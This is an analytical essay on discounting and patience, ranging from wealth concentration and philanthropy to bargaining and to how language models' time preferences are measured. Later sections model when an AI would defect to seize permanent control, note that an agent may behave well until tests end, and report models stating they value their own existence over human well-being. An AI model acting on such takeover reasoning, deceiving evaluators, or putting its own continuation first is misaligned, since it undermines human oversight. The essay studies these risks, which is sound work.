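The reason is easiest to see for households that live off their wealth. If η = 1, a household that discounts at δ spends a share δ of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows at the return on capital minus δ. With a return of 5%, a household that discounts at 1% gets richer by 4% a year, and one that discounts at 1.1% gets richer by 3.9%. This gap of 0.1 percentage points is hard to notice within a lifetime, but over ten thousand years it multiplies the ratio of their wealth by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even if the more patient households start with 1% of all wealth, they own half of it after about 4,600 years and 99.6% after ten thousand.

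The return on capital falls below 5% as the patient households accumulate more. In an economy without growth, they stop adding to their capital when the return reaches their discount rate of 1%. At that return, the less patient households want to spend more than their income every year, so they run down whatever capital they still own. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that if households can't borrow, the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time. The others live on their wages, which would be of little help if AI systems did most of the work.

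Mitra and Sorger also proved that this outcome is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could benefit one household without harming another. The impatient households consumed more at the beginning, as they preferred. But over millennia a household is a long line of descendants, and those born into an impatient household in the year 5000 own nothing because their ancestors consumed so much in 2100.

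Fairly modest policies can prevent such extreme concentration. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can lead to an economy in which less patient people also own capital. In the example above, a yearly tax of 0.1% on the wealth of the patient households would cancel their advantage. The theorem also requires each household to keep the same discount rate forever. If a patient family had a 5% chance in each generation of raising heirs who spend everything, its chance of staying patient for 400 generations would be about one in 800 million. An AI system that could preserve its objective would not have this problem, so the theorem may describe such systems better than families.

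### Patient philanthropy

A donor who counts all years equally could invest her money and let later trustees give away a much larger sum. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, argues that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. One reason is that other funders, and often the beneficiaries, are impatient, so together they spend more on present needs and leave less for later ones than a patient donor would choose.

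*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders with fixed budgets who support the same cause. Extra spending does less good the more the two are already spending in total. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until a certain date, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. This happens even if their discount rates differ only slightly, whereas such a small difference would hardly change what either of them spent if they were buying things for themselves.

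Under Trammell's formulas, the patient funder gives nothing for 53 years if the two budgets are equal, the discount rates are 2% and 0.5%, and η = 1. If its investments return 5% a year, its budget grows about 14-fold in that time.

The impatient funder benefits from this arrangement, an effect Trammell calls a first-mover advantage. It spends 3.1% of its budget in the first year, rather than the 2% it would spend alone, because it knows that the patient funder cares about later years and will take over when the impatient funder's money runs out. If both had to commit to their schedules at the same time, the impatient funder would make its budget last 80 years.

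A law that forced foundations to pay out a minimum share each year would therefore greatly reduce what a small patient funder could achieve. Its money would add almost nothing to the large sums others are spending now, and it would miss the later period when it would have been the only funder. Trammell proves that as such a funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, it would give up nearly everything it has to avoid the rule. In 2021, American senators proposed a similar rule for donor-advised funds, which hold money for later giving. These funds contained almost $150 billion.

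### What happened to Franklin's money

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* quotes his will, in which he forecast that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city was to spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000.

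Benjamin Franklin's funds in Boston and Philadelphia both lasted for two hundred years but grew far less than he expected. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) reports that together they held $6.5 million in 1991, compared with a forecast of $36 million. According to TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation*, defaults by borrowers drained the funds in the mid-19th century. The decline of the apprenticeship system also left fewer people who qualified for loans. Boston gave up on the loans and invested in shares, and by 1990 its fund was worth almost $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.

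A return of about 4.1% a year instead of 5% would explain the whole shortfall. That is a respectable return, but the funds served Franklin's purpose poorly. He wanted the money lent to young tradesmen for the entire two centuries, and Yenawine points out that the managers of both funds failed to keep doing this. When the term ended, Philadelphia at first decided to spend its share on promoting tourism, and changed its plan only after public protest.

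Other long-lived charities drift from their founders' wishes. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, a study of American foundations, found that administrative costs relative to grants rise by about 12% as soon as the last living donor dies. Managers apparently spend more on the organisation when no donor is alive to monitor them.

Expropriation is a larger danger over millennia. If a fund has a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything to a conqueror or a hostile government, it has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 10²¹ of lasting ten thousand. Critics of patient philanthropy point out that founders in the Islamic world set up many thousands of charitable endowments meant to be permanent, and very few survive. Defenders answer that one conquest can destroy thousands of endowments together, so the failures are not independent and the yearly risk may be lower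 than their number suggests. That seems right, but it also means that dividing the money among many funds in the same country gives little protection.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* treats extinction, expropriation and changes in values as reasons for a patient donor to discount. Expropriation and changes in values lower the expected return even when a donor spreads money across several funds, and historical market returns don't reflect this loss. The risk of expropriation probably also grows with the fund. A government might ignore a fund that owned a thousandth of the country's wealth, but it would hardly ignore one that owned half, and critics expect voters to outlaw such funds long before they grow that large. Patience therefore works best as a way to accumulate wealth when other people don't object or can't intervene.

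### Waiting until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider an advanced civilisation that might wait because its energy would become more useful later, much as a fund waits because its investments grow. They offer this as a possible reason we see no aliens, since early civilisations may have expanded, secured their resources and then gone dormant. They call this dormancy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

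The argument rests on a law of physics called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is a constant. In principle, a computer can do most of its work without erasing anything, but it still has to correct errors, and this means erasing bits. The cheapest way to get rid of the resulting heat is to release it into the coldest surroundings available. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, it will cool to about 3×10⁻³⁰ degrees, which takes roughly 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy, could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe could power now.

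This waiting would eventually end because the temperature stops falling, whereas the planner with a growing fund never spends it. A civilisation might stop waiting sooner, after about 270 billion years, when further cooling no longer reduces the errors in its memory.

If value rises in proportion to computation, waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain is worthwhile only when the discount rate is below about five billionths of a percent a year. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why a civilisation might discount so little. It may have almost eliminated the risks to its survival, and only patient civilisations are likely to undertake projects on this scale. It could also switch itself off and experience the wait as an instant, so even a civilisation that discounts over the time it experiences would lose very little. But the risk from rivals and accidents still accumulates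 in calendar time, so the hazard rate must be below the same figure whether or not anyone is awake. Waiting only ten thousand years would achieve almost nothing, because the temperature of space would fall by less than one part in a million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument. They say the resource a computer uses up is order, meaning how far matter is from its most disordered state. One bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature.

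For example, a civilisation could run an engine between a hot rock and a cold one. Heat flowing through the engine provides the work to erase bits, and the disorder from those bits goes into the cold rock. This can continue until both rocks are equally warm. The number of bits the civilisation can erase depends on how far the rocks were from that final state, and that number would be the same in a trillion years. The temperature of space doesn't matter, because none of the heat goes into space.

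Our universe is full of matter at different temperatures, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues would apply only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the order in it, and that until then the civilisation has no reason to delay. Bennett and colleagues add that their simple model leaves out some features of an expanding universe, which could undermine both sides' conclusions.

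If the rebuttal is correct, a patient civilisation should acquire resources early and rapidly, much as in the theorems about patience and power, and wait only at the very end. Stars constantly turn order into disorder by shining into empty space, so a civilisation that wants to use that order later has to reach them before it is lost.

### Splitting a gain

Patience also affects how two parties divide something. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple form of bargaining in which two players can share one unit if they agree on how to split it. The first player proposes a split. If the second refuses, a time step passes and the second makes a proposal, and they alternate until one accepts. The players' discount factors per step are γ₁ and γ₂.

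Let x be the share the first player gets when it is the one proposing, and y the share the second player gets when it is proposing. A player accepts any offer at least as good as what it could get by refusing and proposing a step later. The first player therefore offers the second exactly γ₂y, and the second offers the first exactly γ₁x:

1 − x = γ₂y and 1 − y = γ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − γ₂(1 − γ₁x), and so

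x = (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

With γ₁ = 0.999 and γ₂ = 0.95, the first player gets 0.05/0.05095, or about 98%. The table shows what a player with γ = 0.999 receives against various opponents.

| Opponent's γ | Share if the player proposes first | Share if the opponent proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.99 | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 50.03% | 49.97% |
| 0.9999 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

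When offers follow each other quickly, it hardly matters who goes first, and the split depends only on the ratio of the players' discount rates. If those rates are r₁ and r₂, player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). A player that discounts at 0.1% a year gets about 98% against one that discounts at 5%, and so does a player at 0.01% against one at 0.5%. An agent can therefore be patient by ordinary standards and still get only a small share when bargaining with a much more patient one.

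In this model the players never wait, because they agree on the first offer. The patient player gets more only because both know that a delay would hurt it less. If an impatient player's discount rate is hidden from the other side, it can pretend to be patient, and delays become likely as each tests the other.

The patient player's advantage also shrinks if the impatient player can get a better deal elsewhere. Someone who could get 0.3 units from another partner won't accept 2%, so the patient player has to offer at least 0.3. Patience helps here only because nothing happens until both sides agree. In Trammell's model, the impatient funder could act alone and leave the patient one to deal with the consequences, which reversed the advantage.

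### When patience sustains cooperation

Once two parties have made a bargain, each may be tempted to break it. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If they play only once, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But suppose they play indefinitely, and each threatens to defect forever after a single defection by the other. A player that always cooperates gets 3/(1 − γ). A player that defects gets 5 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

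3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.99, cooperating is worth 300 and defecting 104. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat doesn't deter defection.

Similar threats could help Trammell's two funders. He proves that any feasible spending plan that both funders prefer to his simple equilibrium can also be an equilibrium, if each would punish the other for departing from the plan. However, we can't predict from the theory which of the many possible agreements they would reach.

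Cooperation of this kind also depends on having no known last step. If both players know that the game ends after step 30, neither has any reason to cooperate at step 30. A threat to stop cooperating at step 30 therefore cannot deter either player from defecting at step 29, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. An AI system whose objective has a fixed end date faces the same problem, however patient it is until then.

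### When one defection wins everything

The threat of future punishment assumes that the victim will still be able to punish. That assumption fails if a single defection can give one side permanent control. Suppose a successful defector gets 5 at every step from then on, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Defecting is then worth 5/(1 − γ) and cooperating 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is better at every value of γ, and the absolute difference grows as the agent becomes more patient.

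More realistically, the attempt might fail. If it gives permanent control with probability p, and otherwise leads to punishment forever, the player gets 5 now and an average of 1 + 4p at every later step. Cooperating is at least as good if

γ ≥ 0.5/(1 − p).

| Chance that one defection wins control | γ needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1 |
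| More than 50% | No value is high enough |

Patience makes both the punishment and the prize larger, so a very patient agent's decision depends almost entirely on p, its chance of success. With a larger prize, the agent stops cooperating at a lower chance of success. If control were worth 101 units per step instead of 5, even a perfectly patient agent would cooperate only when its chance of success was 2% or less.

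An agent's chance of taking control may also change over time. If the chance is 10% now and a patient agent expects it to be 60% in twenty steps, the agent does best to cooperate for twenty steps and then defect. As with safety tests, its good behaviour until then would be weak evidence of what it will do later.

### Steep discount rates as a means of influence

These results have led some people to suggest that developers should give AI systems steep discount rates, so that humans can influence them through trade. An impatient system would rather spend what it earns, while a very patient one would be hard to influence this way because it would save and invest until it no longer needed anything from us.

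An AI system that discounts at 50% a year would value an asset yielding one unit a year forever at 2 units, while a person who discounts at 1% would value it at 100. Both would gain from a sale at 10 units, so capital would tend to move from such AI systems to people. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the person would get about 98% of any gain the two had to divide.

Supporters of the idea add that people's wishes will change in ways that programmers can't foresee. If people remain the only source of something that serves the system's objectives, they can offer it in return for new kinds of work without rebuilding the system each time.

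A system that discounts steeply might not keep its agreements, because future losses deter it less, as they do a system with a short horizon. Frequent payments can solve this. With a discount rate of 50% a year, γ is only 0.61 per year, which is barely enough to sustain cooperation if people pay the system once a year. But γ per day is 0.9986, so the threat of losing the next day's payment and those after it is effective. The same system gives a reward thirty years away a weight of about 3×10⁻⁷, so it has almost no incentive to pursue long-term schemes.

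Critics of the proposal reply that power matters more than the discount rate. A system much more capable than people might soon own everything worth trading, or take things without bargaining, and people would then have nothing to offer it. These critics think developers should give the system the same goals as people from the beginning. Supporters answer that a programmed goal may turn out to be wrong, and that letting a system pursue that goal does not give people control over the system.

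A steep discount rate could also do harm if it applied to everything the system cares about. A system that cared about people's welfare this year but hardly at all about their welfare in fifty years could credibly threaten to ruin their future, because carrying out the threat would barely set back its own goals. Supporters therefore suggest steeply discounting only the system's own rewards, while having it value people's future welfare as they do themselves. A critic notes that the system doesn't need a time preference of its own to value people's welfare this way, since it could just adopt theirs.

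I think the reply about power is the more important one for very capable systems. Like a short horizon, a steep discount rate mainly discourages slow attempts at control. If taking control required ten years of preparation and sacrifice, the impatient system would at the start give the prize less than 1% of its full weight, while a system that discounted at 0.1% a year would give it 99%. But if payments are daily and an attempt succeeds or fails within a day, the impatient system defects when its chance of success is above about a half, which is nearly the same condition as for a patient system.

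## What time preferences AI systems show in tests

A steep discount rate helps people influence an AI system only if the system has one. It is hard to know in advance whether a language model does, because the preferences it learns may differ from its training objective. Researchers have therefore given models the same kind of questionnaire that psychologists and economists give to people.

### From choices to a discount curve

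A typical question gives the model a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, such as $11 today or $25 in a week. The researcher changes the amounts and asks each question many times, because a model's answers vary. If a model choosing between $500 now and $1,000 in a year picks each about half the time, its discount factor for a year is 0.5. The researcher repeats this for other delays and fits a curve to the factors, usually the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kd), where d is the delay. A higher k means steeper discounting. In this example, k is 1 per year.

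*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), an early study of this kind, offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. The study first checked that each model preferred some money to none and valued money less the longer it was delayed. Only three models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted more steeply than people do.

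Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the values of 23 models in general by forcing them to choose between two states of the world. They showed each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices about delayed rewards followed a hyperbolic curve, and that hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better.

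That could mean that larger models have more definite preferences about time. It could also mean that they are better at imitating human answers, since people's choices are roughly hyperbolic too.

More recent measurements point to more patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and versions of Gemini and Claude on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices with delays of up to about six months. The models' discount rate k was below 0.005 per day, between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013. At the human rate, $1,000 due in a year is worth about $170 now. At the models' rates, it is worth between $390 and $630, still far less than the $951 it would be worth at an interest rate of 5%.

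We can't conclude that models became more patient between 2024 and 2026, because the two studies used different models, questions and delays. The newer result also changed when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with the 4B model becoming less patient and the 8B model more patient.

### Whether the answers form a curve at all

A researcher can calculate the discount rate k from almost any set of answers, even those of a model that always picks the second option or the larger number, whatever the delay. But k measures time preference only if the model's choices respond to delay in an orderly way, and in many of the tested models they don't.

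Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families sums of up to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later reward depended on the delay and on how much larger that reward was (the premium), without assuming a particular discount curve. A longer delay should require a larger premium. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, accepting smaller premiums for longer waits. Qwen3-8B came closest to orderly discounting, although it discounted short delays only weakly and its curve changed when it reasoned before answering.

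Part of the design may have made the pattern harder to detect. In one set of questions, the researchers cycled through seven delays as the immediate sum increased. If they did so in the order listed, $11 today was paired with $25 in 7 days, and $24 today with $25 in 180 days. Longer delays would then tend to come with smaller premiums, making the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. But Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern on the same questions, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

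Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether a model notices that a reward will arrive too late. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

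The researchers gave the same test to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude family, chose an option that met the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models apparently did so with a simple two-way rule that broke down at longer horizons. A high score shows only that a model can use a deadline it is given. A model with that score could still have any discount rate, because the test doesn't measure how much it cares about later outcomes when it has no deadline.

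### Changing a model's patience

The simplest way to change a model's patience is to tell it to be more or less patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) told twelve models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and gave them eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model stated the question at which it would first choose to wait. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instructions could change the factor by at most 0.33.

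Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o's answers varied widely and were, on average, less patient when the prompt asked for a focus on the future. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose to wait longer when playing a finance minister and less time when facing a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they made future-oriented choices. None of the twelve models adjusted its choices to the country where its imagined person lived.

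These tests measured whether models followed an instruction about small sums of money. The most patient answer the scale allows is a discount factor of 0.95. If the delay is four weeks, that compounds to about 0.51 over a year, so a model that counted all times equally would have got the same score as one with a discount rate of 67% a year.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers of Qwen3-4B that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. Activations in these layers cluster by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, and a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99% accuracy.

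The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it was running. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance into 77%. Subtracting the pattern lowered the odds. The model's freely written answers also changed, from dealing with immediate emergencies to discussing strategy. Larger changes to the activations made the text worse.

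They suggest that developers could one day monitor such activations and intervene if a system's time preference drifted. This would help someone who wanted to keep an agent's horizon short, since the agent's own statements might be unreliable. But the evidence comes from one small model and mainly one financial task. The classifier worked best at layer 26 and the intervention at layers 19 to 22, so patience was easiest to read and easiest to change in different layers. The same model missed deadlines about half the time, and its activations contained detailed information about time that often had little effect on its choices.

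### What money and short delays leave open

A model's choices between sums of money are poor evidence of how much it values future welfare because, as Ross and colleagues point out, the rational discount rate for money depends on interest rates. A steep discount curve for dollars doesn't imply a positive δ, and a flat one may only mean that the model has calculated which option pays better.

The delays are also far too short to measure the rates that matter for very long plans. In the earlier comparison, project B, whose benefits start in ten thousand years, beat project A only at rates below about 0.04% a year. At 0.1% a year, $100 today is worth as much as $100.05 in 180 days, and at 0.01% as much as $100.005. Telling which project a model would choose would require a questionnaire precise enough to detect this difference of less than five cents.

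Extending a fitted curve doesn't solve this, because curves that match over a few months can differ enormously later. The table compares a hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.005 per day and an exponential curve that gives the same weight at 180 days.

| Delay | Hyperbolic weight | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 180 days | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| 50 years | 0.01 | 5×10⁻²⁹ |
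| 10,000 years | 5×10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵⁰ |

If a model's answers are somewhat random, either curve could fit them up to 180 days. Even a close hyperbolic fit would be weak evidence of how the model would make choices affecting the year 12,000, since it may have learned how people choose over months from human writing, very little of which describes choices over millennia. Its training data probably also includes descriptions of these experiments, with the usual questions and answers.

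### From stated choices to conduct

A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what it does when carrying out a task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this for concern about other people and the environment. They gave three recent open models fifteen sets of one-off choices, then had them play games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. The models gave the partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games. The gap remained in the last round, where there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the only cause.

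Their questionnaires weren't about time, but there is no obvious reason to trust stated patience more than stated generosity. The games also show why patience is hard to infer from behaviour. In one game, the players draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. A model that takes too much in the first round may discount later rounds heavily, or it may have failed to predict the collapse. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate both a discount factor per round and the probability that the model looks only one round ahead, and they warn that such estimates may not fully separate preferences from mistakes. A discount factor per round also has no fixed yearly equivalent, because a round has no set length.

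Still, a description of a model fitted to its choices in one game generally predicted its choices in another at least as well as assuming that it acted optimally on its instructions. A similar approach may work for patience. Abels and colleagues cite research by Cook and colleagues that infers discounting from how models search for jobs. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a small treat now or wait for a larger one. It tracks how many minutes a model waits and estimates how factors such as an assigned persona change the chance that the model stops waiting at each minute.

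None of these experiments shows a model pursuing a goal beyond its current task, and neither do the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. The most suggestive evidence is from Mazeika and colleagues, who found models that, in their choices, placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being. A system that acted on such a preference would have a reason to look beyond any single task. But the models were answering "A" or "B" to hypothetical questions, and the gap Abels and colleagues found makes it risky to treat those answers as predictions of behaviour.

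### What a test of very long horizons would need

A better questionnaire would use lives or welfare instead of money, and would include the probability that people survive until each date. Otherwise a model that discounts for extinction risk would look impatient. With a stated risk of 0.1% a year, a model with a δ of zero should treat 100 lives in year 100 as equal to about 110 in year 200. A larger premium would suggest pure time preference or confusion.

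The questions should also repeat the same wait at very different distances. Suppose survival is certain, and a model can save 100 lives in year 100 or a larger number in year 200, then faces the same choice between years 10,000 and 10,100. A model that discounts exponentially at 1% a year would choose to wait only if it could save at least 272 lives in both cases. With the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+0.01d), where d is the delay in years, the threshold would be 150 lives in the first case but only 101 in the second. A model that counted all times equally would wait for any number above 100 in both. Tak and colleagues' questions already included a two-week wait starting today and one starting in four weeks, but their analysis groups waits by length, so it can't separate the two. Swapping the order of the options and adding impossible deadlines would reveal models that weren't responding to the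 dates.

To find out how far ahead a system looks when it acts, researchers would have to let it give something up for a later benefit. For example, an agent could run a simulated waste store for a month and earn points for the waste it processes. It could spend some of those points on thicker canisters, which would make no difference until long after the month ended. The instructions wouldn't mention later years. The number of points it gave up to prevent a leak in year 10, year 1,000 or year 10,000 would measure how much weight it gave to each. Another version could let the agent leave resources for a later run of itself, which would test for goals that outlast the task. A later run could also take over the store partway through, to test whether it keeps to the original plan.

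The simulation can skip centuries in a single step, so such a test could be quick and cheap. Its main weakness, which Cohen and colleagues pointed out, is that a capable agent may behave well until the test is over. An agent that spent nothing on the canisters might be indifferent to the year 12,000, or it might have guessed that its operators were looking for signs of long-term plans.
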